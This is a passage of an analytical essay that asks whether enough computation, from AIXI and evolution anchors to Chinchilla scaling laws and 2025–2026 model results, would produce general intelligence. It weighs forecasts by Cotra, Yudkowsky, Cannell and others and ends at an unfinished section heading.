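Counting the possible programs supports the second premise. There are 2^n different strings of n bits, and most do nothing interesting when run as programs. Suppose the shortest generally intelligent program is a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes. Someone who chose a million bits by tossing coins would have one chance in 2^1,000,000 of producing that program. Other intelligent programs would raise the odds of producing one, but nobody expects this method to work.

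Rare things can still be easy to find. Only a minute fraction of a neural network's possible parameter settings let it recognise a cat, yet training routinely finds such settings because a series of small improvements leads to them. So the second premise rules out finding the right program by chance but not by search, and the third step depends on how much computation a search would take.

### The unlimited computer

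If a computer could perform any number of operations in an instant, its programmer would not need to know how intelligence works, because the computer could try every possible program and use whichever ones did well. Two mathematical constructions make this idea precise.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a method, now called Solomonoff induction, for predicting how a sequence of bits will continue. The method first fixes a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. It then runs every possible program on that machine and keeps those whose output begins with the bits observed so far. A program l bits long gets a weight of 2^-l, so each extra bit halves its weight. If M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

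Suppose the observed bits are 01 repeated ten times. A program that prints 01 forever might be 20 bits long, while one that prints the same twenty bits and then only 1s might be 40 bits long. The shorter program has 2^20 times the weight of the longer one, so considering only these two, the method makes 0 about a million times as likely as 1 to be the next bit.

Solomonoff also proved that the method works when the bits come from a random process that a computer could simulate. If the shortest description of that process is K bits long, the expected total of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities is at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence continues. For a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most about 350 over endless predictions, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

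In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this method from prediction to action and called the result AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It treats every program as a possible world that responds to actions with observations and rewards, and it discards the programs that disagree with what has happened so far. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for every possible history. AIXI gives each policy π the value

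V(π) = sum over the remaining programs q of 2^-l(q) × R(q, π),

where l(q) is the length of q and R(q, π) is the total reward the policy would collect in that world up to some fixed future time. It then follows the policy with the highest value.

This definition contains no facts about language, physics or chess. On an unlimited computer, someone would only have to write perhaps a page of code to implement it, and the resulting system would learn to do well in an enormous range of environments.

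Even a very fast computer could not run AIXI exactly, because it would have to complete infinitely many steps. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them.

Hutter therefore also defined AIXItl, a version that a real computer could run in principle. It runs only programs of at most l bits, each for at most t steps per decision. After an initial set-up, each decision takes time of order t × 2^l, because there are about 2^l programs to run.

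A limit of 1,000 bits allows programs of only 125 bytes, about as much text as one long sentence. But there are about 2^1,000, or 10^301, such programs, so even running each for a single step would take about 10^301 operations per decision. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

Faster hardware barely helps AIXItl, because doubling the compute lets it consider programs only one bit longer. With all the compute used to train Grok 4, AIXItl could run every 88-bit program for one step, and 88 bits is enough for eleven characters of text.

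The claim that compute is not enough is about feasible amounts of compute. A page of code would be enough if compute were infinite, but exhaustive search fails with any amount that a physical machine could supply. A useful program therefore has to contain either much more knowledge or a much better way of searching. In the notation introduced earlier, C(A, L, v) can be finite for a very simple algorithm A and still be far more than any machine we could build would provide.

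Even with unlimited compute, AIXI needs observations that it cannot compute for itself. Before it has any, it can judge possible worlds only by the length of their programs, so it could not calculate which city it was in. Someone must also define the reward. If every policy earned the same reward, AIXI would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

The remaining choice is the reference machine, which determines how long each program is. This choice matters less for prediction as observations accumulate, but it can affect action permanently. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI expect disaster whenever it departs from some arbitrary policy. As long as that policy earns a reasonable reward, AIXI never tries anything else and so never discovers its mistake.

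### Evolution as a search that succeeded

Biological evolution produced human intelligence without trying every possible genome and without any understanding of minds. If a computer could repeat that search, a simple method and as much computation as evolution used would be enough to produce general intelligence.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined this reasoning in the work of Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, and distinguished two arguments. One is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so designing it cannot be extremely hard and human engineers should be able to do it too. The other is that engineers could produce intelligence by running evolution on a fast enough computer.

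To estimate how fast that computer must be, they counted neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each of them a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons, which is generous, makes 10^24 neurons, and a further factor of ten allows for all other animals. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, and the most detailed models need about 10^10. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life did. With the simple model, the calculation is

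10^25 neurons × 10^3 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The bottom of the range seems too low, because the least computationally demanding models they mention reduce the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000, to 10^34 FLOP/s. The world's fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16 FLOP/s.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used evolution as one of six "biological anchors" for estimating the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI defines this anchor as all the computation performed during evolution since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give her estimate as 10^41 FLOP. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With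 Bio Anchors?*, gives it as 10^45, but this is probably a slip, since Ahuja and Schmidt studied this anchor specifically and attribute 10^45 to another writer, Ege Erdil.

All the nervous systems on Earth together performed an estimated 10^41 FLOP over about 10^16 seconds, an average of about 10^25 FLOP/s. Almost all of this comes from nematodes, tiny worms with very simple brains but vast populations. The total of 10^41 FLOP is about 200 trillion times the training compute of Grok 4, so nobody has the compute to repeat evolution this way.

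An engineer could probably evolve intelligence with less computation than natural evolution would require. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of it went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. In dangerous environments, animals often died before they could benefit from a better ability to learn. An engineer could select for intelligence directly and set tests of gradually increasing difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude.

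A computer running an artificial evolution might also have to simulate a world for its creatures to act in. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that counting neurons leaves out the environment in which the animals lived. In the estimates that Ahuja and Schmidt collected, the computation this adds depends heavily on the world's level of detail. Some versions add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP or somewhat more, which is negligible beside 10^41. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would raise the total to 10^60.

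Erdil avoided the problem of detail by starting from the energy the Earth received from the Sun. He converted it to computation at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this was too high, since few natural processes come close to that limit. They instead used the rates at which the human brain and body turn energy into computation, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. Both are close to Cotra's estimate, which she reached by a different method. But these figures are based only on the energy available to nature, and a digital computer might need far more operations to imitate a natural process than the conversion from energy allows for.

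Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment would need to be realistic. They think an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. This seems reasonable, since programs already learn in simple games and theorem-proving systems, but nobody has evolved a general intelligence in such a world.

A more basic problem is that evolution may have been lucky. Even if human-level intelligence arose on only one in 10^1,000 planets with life, everyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would live on one of those planets. Our existence is therefore weak evidence about how hard the search was. If it was that hard, 10^41 FLOP is only the compute used in the attempt that succeeded, and almost every rerun would fail.

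Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours theories with more observers, and hence theories on which intelligence evolves often. Shulman and Bostrom note that this holds almost regardless of the biological evidence, which some people find objectionable. Under the main alternatives, the details of evolutionary history matter more.

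Separate lineages sometimes develop similar abilities, which is called convergent evolution. The selection effect does not explain cases such as tool use in crows, because people could be here to ask the question even if crows had never used tools. Such cases suggest that evolution can produce a fair degree of intelligence without extraordinary luck, but they are weaker evidence about the last step to human ability. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be exceptionally hard to evolve, although the evidence rules out many specific ways it might be hard. They think evolution should make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

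### A human lifetime of computation

Evolution produced the genome, but a person learns most of what they know within a single lifetime. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes of data. This is far too little to specify the strengths of 10^14 or more synapses individually, though it could easily hold a learning algorithm and a plan for the brain.

It is therefore natural to ask how much computation a brain performs while it learns. Cotra's lifetime anchor runs from birth to the age of 32, or about 10^9 seconds. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is

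10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its 2023 language model. That is 20 times the lifetime figure, and the estimate for Grok 4 is 500 times. However, Carlsmith's wider range for the brain puts a lifetime's computation between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 falls within that range, and the one for Grok 4 is above it.

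Neither GPT-4 nor Grok 4 learns as people do. Cannell estimates that an adult has heard and read the equivalent of about a billion tokens, while Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind built in 2022, trained on about a thousand times as many. People also keep learning from experience, whereas the parameters of GPT-4 and Grok 4 stay fixed unless their developers train them further.

This point is about how the models learn. Both still have a wide range of skills, and later models have more. In February 2026, Alexander described AI systems as able to do most tasks that take people seconds and progressing through tasks that take hours.

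The comparison does refute the idea that any reasonable learning method will produce a human-like learner once it has used as much computation as a growing brain. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, the methods behind GPT-4 and Grok 4 used more computation than that without producing such a learner, so 10^24 FLOP is not sufficient for those algorithms, in the sense used earlier.

That much computation may be enough for another algorithm. A brain apparently learns with about that much, although it starts with a design that evolution found. The training data could also be part of the explanation, since a child sees, touches and moves things, while these models learned mostly from material that people had produced. The comparison also doesn't show what present methods would do with much more compute. Cotra allowed for artificial systems that learn less efficiently than brains, and her median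 estimate for the lifetime anchor, using the methods of 2020, was about 10^28 FLOP, which is 20 times Grok 4's training compute.

### Cannell's case for computation

Cannell has made the strongest claim for lifetime computation as a measure of intelligence. In 2022, he proposed that the performance of a brain or an artificial network is roughly proportional to

P = C × T,

where C is the number of operations in one cycle of the system and T is the number of cycles over which it learns. For an artificial network, P is the training compute. For an animal, it is the computation its brain performs up to maturity. He estimated P for eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks, including these:

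| System | P, in operations | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 | Flying, navigating, foraging |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | Classifying pictures |
| Lizard | 10^19 | General animal behaviour |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | Playing Go at a professional level |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Tool use and planning |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
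| Human | 10^25 | General intelligence |

The human figure is ten times the one above because Cannell assumed that an artificial network would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to match the brain. The animals rank in the order most people would expect. The artificial systems don't follow this pattern as well, since AlphaGo has a higher P than a lizard but can only play Go. Cannell's explanation is that generality also requires compute, so a specialised system can reach a high standard at its own task with much less compute than a general one.

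He also argues that the human brain has no special design that would explain our abilities. It closely resembles an enlarged primate brain, and he thinks too few generations separate us from our ancestors for evolution to have added a major new component. In his view, humans had enough lifetime computation to develop language and pass on what they learned. A large brain then became much more valuable because each generation could learn from the accumulated experience of earlier ones.

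The pattern is evidence that lifetime computation matters, since no known animal with very little of it has broad intelligence. But Cannell limited his claim to systems with sufficiently flexible and efficient designs, and he chose successful ones as his examples. Evolution removes animals whose brains waste energy, and researchers rarely publish networks that waste a training budget. The pattern therefore shows what computation does for programs that already work. Cannell's full table also includes Ethereum, which uses more computation than any brain or network but cannot learn.

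Cannell also needs other factors to explain some cases. Long-finned pilot whales have about twice as many neurons in the cortex as people do, and perhaps more synapses in all, yet they have no technology. He argues that this is because they mature faster and live in the open ocean, where there is less to learn and little chance to use tools. He may well be right, but then the quality of experience matters as well as the quantity of computation. His ranking also compares systems that do very different things. He concedes that most of the artificial systems are too specialised to compare directly, so the table contains fewer real tests of his theory than it appears to.

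Cannell accepts that general intelligence may require new algorithms, and he does not believe that simply enlarging existing models will produce it. He thinks researchers have plenty of ideas but need expensive hardware to test them, so better algorithms will follow once the hardware is available. On this basis, he gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032.

### The argument over biological forecasts

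Cotra's forecast also started from the brain, but it tried to account for the cost of creating the program. In her three neural-network anchors, the training compute is

F × H × N.

F is the compute the model uses for each second of its experience, and N is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. H might be a second for a model that predicts the next word and years for one that learns to run a company.

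Cotra set F at about 10^16 FLOP per second of experience and assumed about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the human brain. Her median estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending mainly on the horizon H, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty. A year contains about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so changing the horizon alone from one second to one year raises the estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude.

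She combined these anchors with the others and projected when someone could afford the required compute. According to Alexander's earlier post *Biological Anchors*, her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody infers that intelligent machines will arrive when computers have 20 watts of power. Computers use energy differently from brains, and he saw no reason to expect the first generally intelligent programs to use computation the way brains do. In his view, when such programs arrive depends on the available hardware, on what people know about building minds, and on how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first of these but have no graph of the other two.

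He also argued that the evolution estimate had always been predictably too high, because it measures the compute needed by someone who knows nothing about how to design a mind, and researchers keep learning more. Cotra's model did account for better algorithms, by halving the required compute every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that real advances do not reduce the required compute at a steady rate. If they did, someone using the techniques of 2006 could have reproduced any achievement of 2021 with about fifty times as much compute, which he considered absurd.

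Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered that Cotra's method was better at setting a limit on the date than at predicting it exactly. If a brute-force route would work, then by the time people can afford it, someone will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. Better methods that are still unknown can only bring the date forward, so the calculation gives a soft upper limit without assuming that anyone will use the methods of 2020. He noted that Cotra had already made this argument in the report.

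Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. An amount of computation is an upper limit on what is needed only if the method works with that amount, and he suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design was a strong contender. This is their main disagreement, and facts about the brain cannot settle it. The evolution anchor is a more plausible upper limit because evolution did produce general intelligence, but the selection effect weakens even that argument.

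By 2026, both sides had turned out to be partly right. Alexander judged that AI had improved fairly smoothly and measurably, as Cotra assumed, without the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. But Cotra's median date looked much too late. Using John Crox's 2025 comparison with Epoch's data, Alexander traced most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch estimated 200%, a threefold gain. Combined with growth in hardware and spending, this meant that usable compute grew 10.7-fold per year, compared with the 3.6-fold her model implied.

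Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She based her estimate mostly on a study of how much less compute researchers needed by 2019 to classify pictures as well as AlexNet. Alexander thinks this was misleading because progress can be much slower on an easy, well-studied task than at the frontier. Cotra's strange collection of anchors mattered little, since keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the forecast.

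Alexander's figures suggest that better algorithms contributed almost as much as compute to the improvement in AI since 2020, although he credits mainly compute. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold per year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so better algorithms account for almost half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of Cotra's model, the predicted date moved to 2030. That date still depends on the assumption, which Yudkowsky disputed, that some large but affordable amount of computation is enough for a descendant of today's methods.

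## Whether enlarging present AI methods is enough

In its strongest form, the assumption behind the biological forecasts is that developers could reach general intelligence by using more parameters, data and training compute, without changing their methods.

To test the claim that enlarging present AI methods is enough, we must first define the method. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The network is nearly always a transformer, a design from 2017 that can draw on all the earlier tokens when it processes each new one. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and, since 2024, to reason at length before it answers. The claim is specific enough to be proved wrong if the method is defined as pre-training a transformer on text, with a little post-training at the end,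 but almost any future success would confirm it if the method includes all neural networks.

The best evidence that enlarging present methods is enough would be a series of ever larger models, trained by the same recipe, whose abilities broadened until the largest could do nearly all the mental work people do. The claim would look weaker if some important ability stayed near zero while the models grew a thousandfold, or if developers ran out of data or hardware before reaching that level. A single failure proves little, since a believer can always ask for a larger model. The claim therefore needs a size limit, such as the largest training run anyone could afford in the next ten years.

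### What the Chinchilla law predicts

The most predictable effect of scale is a fall in a model's error at guessing the next token. This error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^-2, or about 13.5%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for this loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with

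L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The formula became known as the Chinchilla law, after the model that DeepMind built to test it.

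The constants DeepMind published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in DeepMind's paper and fitted the formula again. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. The published constants put the best amount of data at about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones put it at about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla itself.

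| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so training compute is C = 6ND. For a fixed C, a larger model must train on less text. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would reduce it as much as 1% more text, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Since α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is about one half. A developer with a hundred times the compute should therefore make the model about ten times larger and train it on about ten times as much text.

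Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The corrected law gives its loss as

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

With ten times the compute, N and D each grow by a factor of √10, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and the loss becomes

L = 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211.

The tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.053, or 2.7%. The typical probability for the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Even a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%, so the increase removes about a third of the avoidable loss.

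The original constants predict a fall of 0.067 for the same increase, so the two fits give roughly the same prediction for the next tenfold increase. Their values of E differ by 0.12, which is more than twice what the tenfold increase achieves. The law therefore predicts the effect of the next increase more reliably than it estimates how far a model is from perfect prediction.

The law also becomes less reliable far from the experiments behind it. Developers often train a small model on much more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this because a small model is cheaper to run, and the 20-token ratio minimises only the training loss. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) tested very long training runs of this kind and found that the models kept improving, but more slowly than the law predicts. No single set of constants in the law fitted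 both the smallest model and the larger ones.

### Lower loss and new abilities

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability, so predicting the loss does not predict whether a model will have that ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on following a certain kind of mathematical argument, and a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The average falls by only 0.0004, which is too small to notice next to the 0.053 from general improvement. The law could hold almost exactly whether or not the model learned to follow such arguments.

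DeepMind's models show how loosely loss and ability are connected. The earlier Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about as much compute as Chinchilla. The corrected law predicts that Gopher's loss would be only about 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. DeepMind had also changed a few training details, so the lower loss may not explain the whole difference.

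Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Differences in a single subject may be partly due to chance, but three of the four require exact reasoning. Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate collection of 62 tasks, where Chinchilla did worse on only four, including mathematical induction and judging logical arguments.

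Abilities can also appear suddenly as models grow (emergence), and larger models sometimes do worse at a task than smaller ones (inverse scaling). Some of the sudden gains come from steady improvement on the individual steps of a task. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. A model's failure at a long task is therefore poor evidence that a somewhat larger model will fail.

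Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, tried to estimate how much scale general intelligence would need if scale were sufficient. On one part of the BIG-bench collection, where zero is chance and 100 is near-perfect, models gained about four points for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 would take 10^15 times as many parameters. But Google's largest model, PaLM, was improving faster, and Barak reported another researcher's rough estimate that models would reach expert performance on 80% of the tasks at 1 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with PaLM's half a trillion or so. Both extrapolations started from much the same results, so a score at one size doesn't reliably predict when a model will master a task.

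### How text can run out before compute does

If the amount of text is fixed, making the model larger can remove only the loss that comes from having too few parameters, which is 0.0815 for Chinchilla. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would therefore lower the loss by less than the 0.088 that the law predicts for a model trained with a hundred times the compute and ten times the text.

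Larger models need much more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that the best training run for a model with 1 trillion parameters uses 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the best run for 10 trillion parameters uses 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with the data, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to a different collection of web text, and its constants also imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

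In a 2024 paper called *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

This is about 54 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year. At that rate, it would grow 54-fold in two and a half years. Factories can make more chips each year, but people will not write another 300 trillion tokens in that time.

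Developers can go further by training on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on a text up to four times was almost as useful as training on new text, but further repetition soon lost its value. If this held for the largest models, four passes would let developers use about 16 times as much compute before they ran short of text. Barak suggested images, video and interactive simulations as other sources of data.

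A model can also use compute to produce its own training data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is also a different method from predicting human text, so relying on it to overcome the shortage of text means giving up the claim that scaling up text prediction is enough.

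### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

The best-known argument for scale is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published in 2020 after OpenAI released GPT-3. A model that predicts text first learns common words and grammar, which removes most of the avoidable error. The remaining error occurs where the next word depends on facts, people's motives or a long line of reasoning. To keep reducing its error, the model must therefore learn to do something like thinking. In its strong form, the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, simply training larger versions will produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour.

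This is a reason to care about differences as small as 0.053. If Gwern is right, much of what separates a language model from a thinker is in the last part of the loss. But his argument does not show how low the loss has to be, or that training will reach that level. Barak accepted that a perfect predictor of text could in principle learn to act well in any situation, but doubted that scale alone would bring a model close enough to perfection.

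In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make use of growing computation had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human knowledge. He drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and singled out two general methods, search and learning. People often cite the essay to support the view that enlarging present methods is enough. But Sutton was advising researchers on which methods to develop, and he did not claim that any existing method needed only a larger computer.

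In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models do not fully follow his lesson. He said they use enormous amounts of computation but learn by imitating what people have written, with no goal in the world and no way to find out whether their actions worked. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Someone can therefore accept his lesson and still reject the claim that enlarging language models is enough.

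Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large. In a comment that Simon Willison reposted, he wrote that after GPT-3, better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", although he added that this might not last.

By late 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought the "age of scaling" had ended. Whatcott (2025), in *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold*, quotes him using that phrase for 2020 to 2025 and saying he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would change everything. Whatcott takes this as a retreat from the idea that scaling leads to general intelligence. Sutskever still wanted big computers, but for research into new methods.

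Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that a system cannot learn enough about the physical world from text. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed disappointing results on technology he considered unreliable from the start. In September 2026, he also disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was generally intelligent, the newspaper Expansión reported.

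Testing each objection would require different evidence. Marcus's would weaken if models became reliable over long tasks, whatever their training data. LeCun's is about what models can learn from text, so a model that also learned from video or from acting in simulations could succeed without proving him wrong.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers on how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

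The survey had 475 respondents. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a page of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that 67% were academic and 19% corporate. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose the one on robots and other AI with a body. AAAI warned about self-selection for that topic. If about a third answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents roughly 120 people.

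The question was also broader than many accounts of it. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes it as a question about adding more computing power and data to current models, but "current AI approaches" could include reinforcement learning, search and anything else in use at the time. People who thought language models needed only one new component and people who thought the whole field was on the wrong track might both have answered "unlikely".

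The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses that the report's panel of 24 researchers identified. The systems had trouble with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not keep learning after training, and lacked a human-like memory of events. These are reasonable grounds to doubt that scale alone is enough, since none of them obviously disappears as the loss falls. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, before most of the evidence discussed below, so the survey shows what researchers expected rather than whether they were right.

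### Why the gains of 2025 and 2026 do not isolate scale

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was close to a direct test of more pre-training, since it used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explaining that the company had to spread the training over several computing clusters because no single one was large enough. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and ten times as much per output token.

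GPT-4.5 may have improved about as much as its scale should have allowed, although many people considered it a disappointment. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. Meta released them within eight months, so improvements in method should account for little of the difference between them. On this estimate, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected from its additional compute. The comparison applies a trend from Meta's models to an OpenAI model, but it is closer to a controlled test of scale than most of the evidence.

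Meanwhile, from about September 2024, developers had been using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which was a cheaper way to improve them. Epoch AI estimates that this let companies cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

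OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding. This is strong evidence that more training compute was not the main reason for the improvement.

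Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run, so it does not show that OpenAI needed less computation overall. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Post-training also benefits from scale. Epoch cites an estimate that companies were increasing the compute for it tenfold every four months, and thought they could keep this up for little more than a year before it took up a large share of the total. For this reason, Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

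The ARC-AGI puzzles, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, are meant to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from very little information. In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same rule to a new grid. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used low scores on such puzzles as a reason to expect no general intelligence this decade. The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose from about 3% to above 90% in about 14 months, which removes one of the post's reasons but does not prove its prediction wrong.

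During those 14 months, companies trained models with more compute, improved post-training, and let models use more computation on each question. Some may also have trained on similar puzzles. The result is good evidence that systems descended from present methods can learn to solve such puzzles. It would support the claim about scale alone only if someone showed that a larger but otherwise identical model would have made the same gain.

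ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored below 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays.

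The model had the same parameters and training in both tests, so training compute cannot explain the 37-point difference. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparison with other models, and it does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. But the higher score shows that Astra could already solve nearly all the games and needed better software around it to do so. Testing a model with poor surrounding software can therefore make a limit of the software look like a limit of scale.

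To measure the effect of scale alone, a company would have to train the same design at several sizes, with the same kinds of data, post-training and harness. At the largest sizes, each model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company spending that much has a strong incentive to include its latest improvements.

### How much more scale the hardware allows

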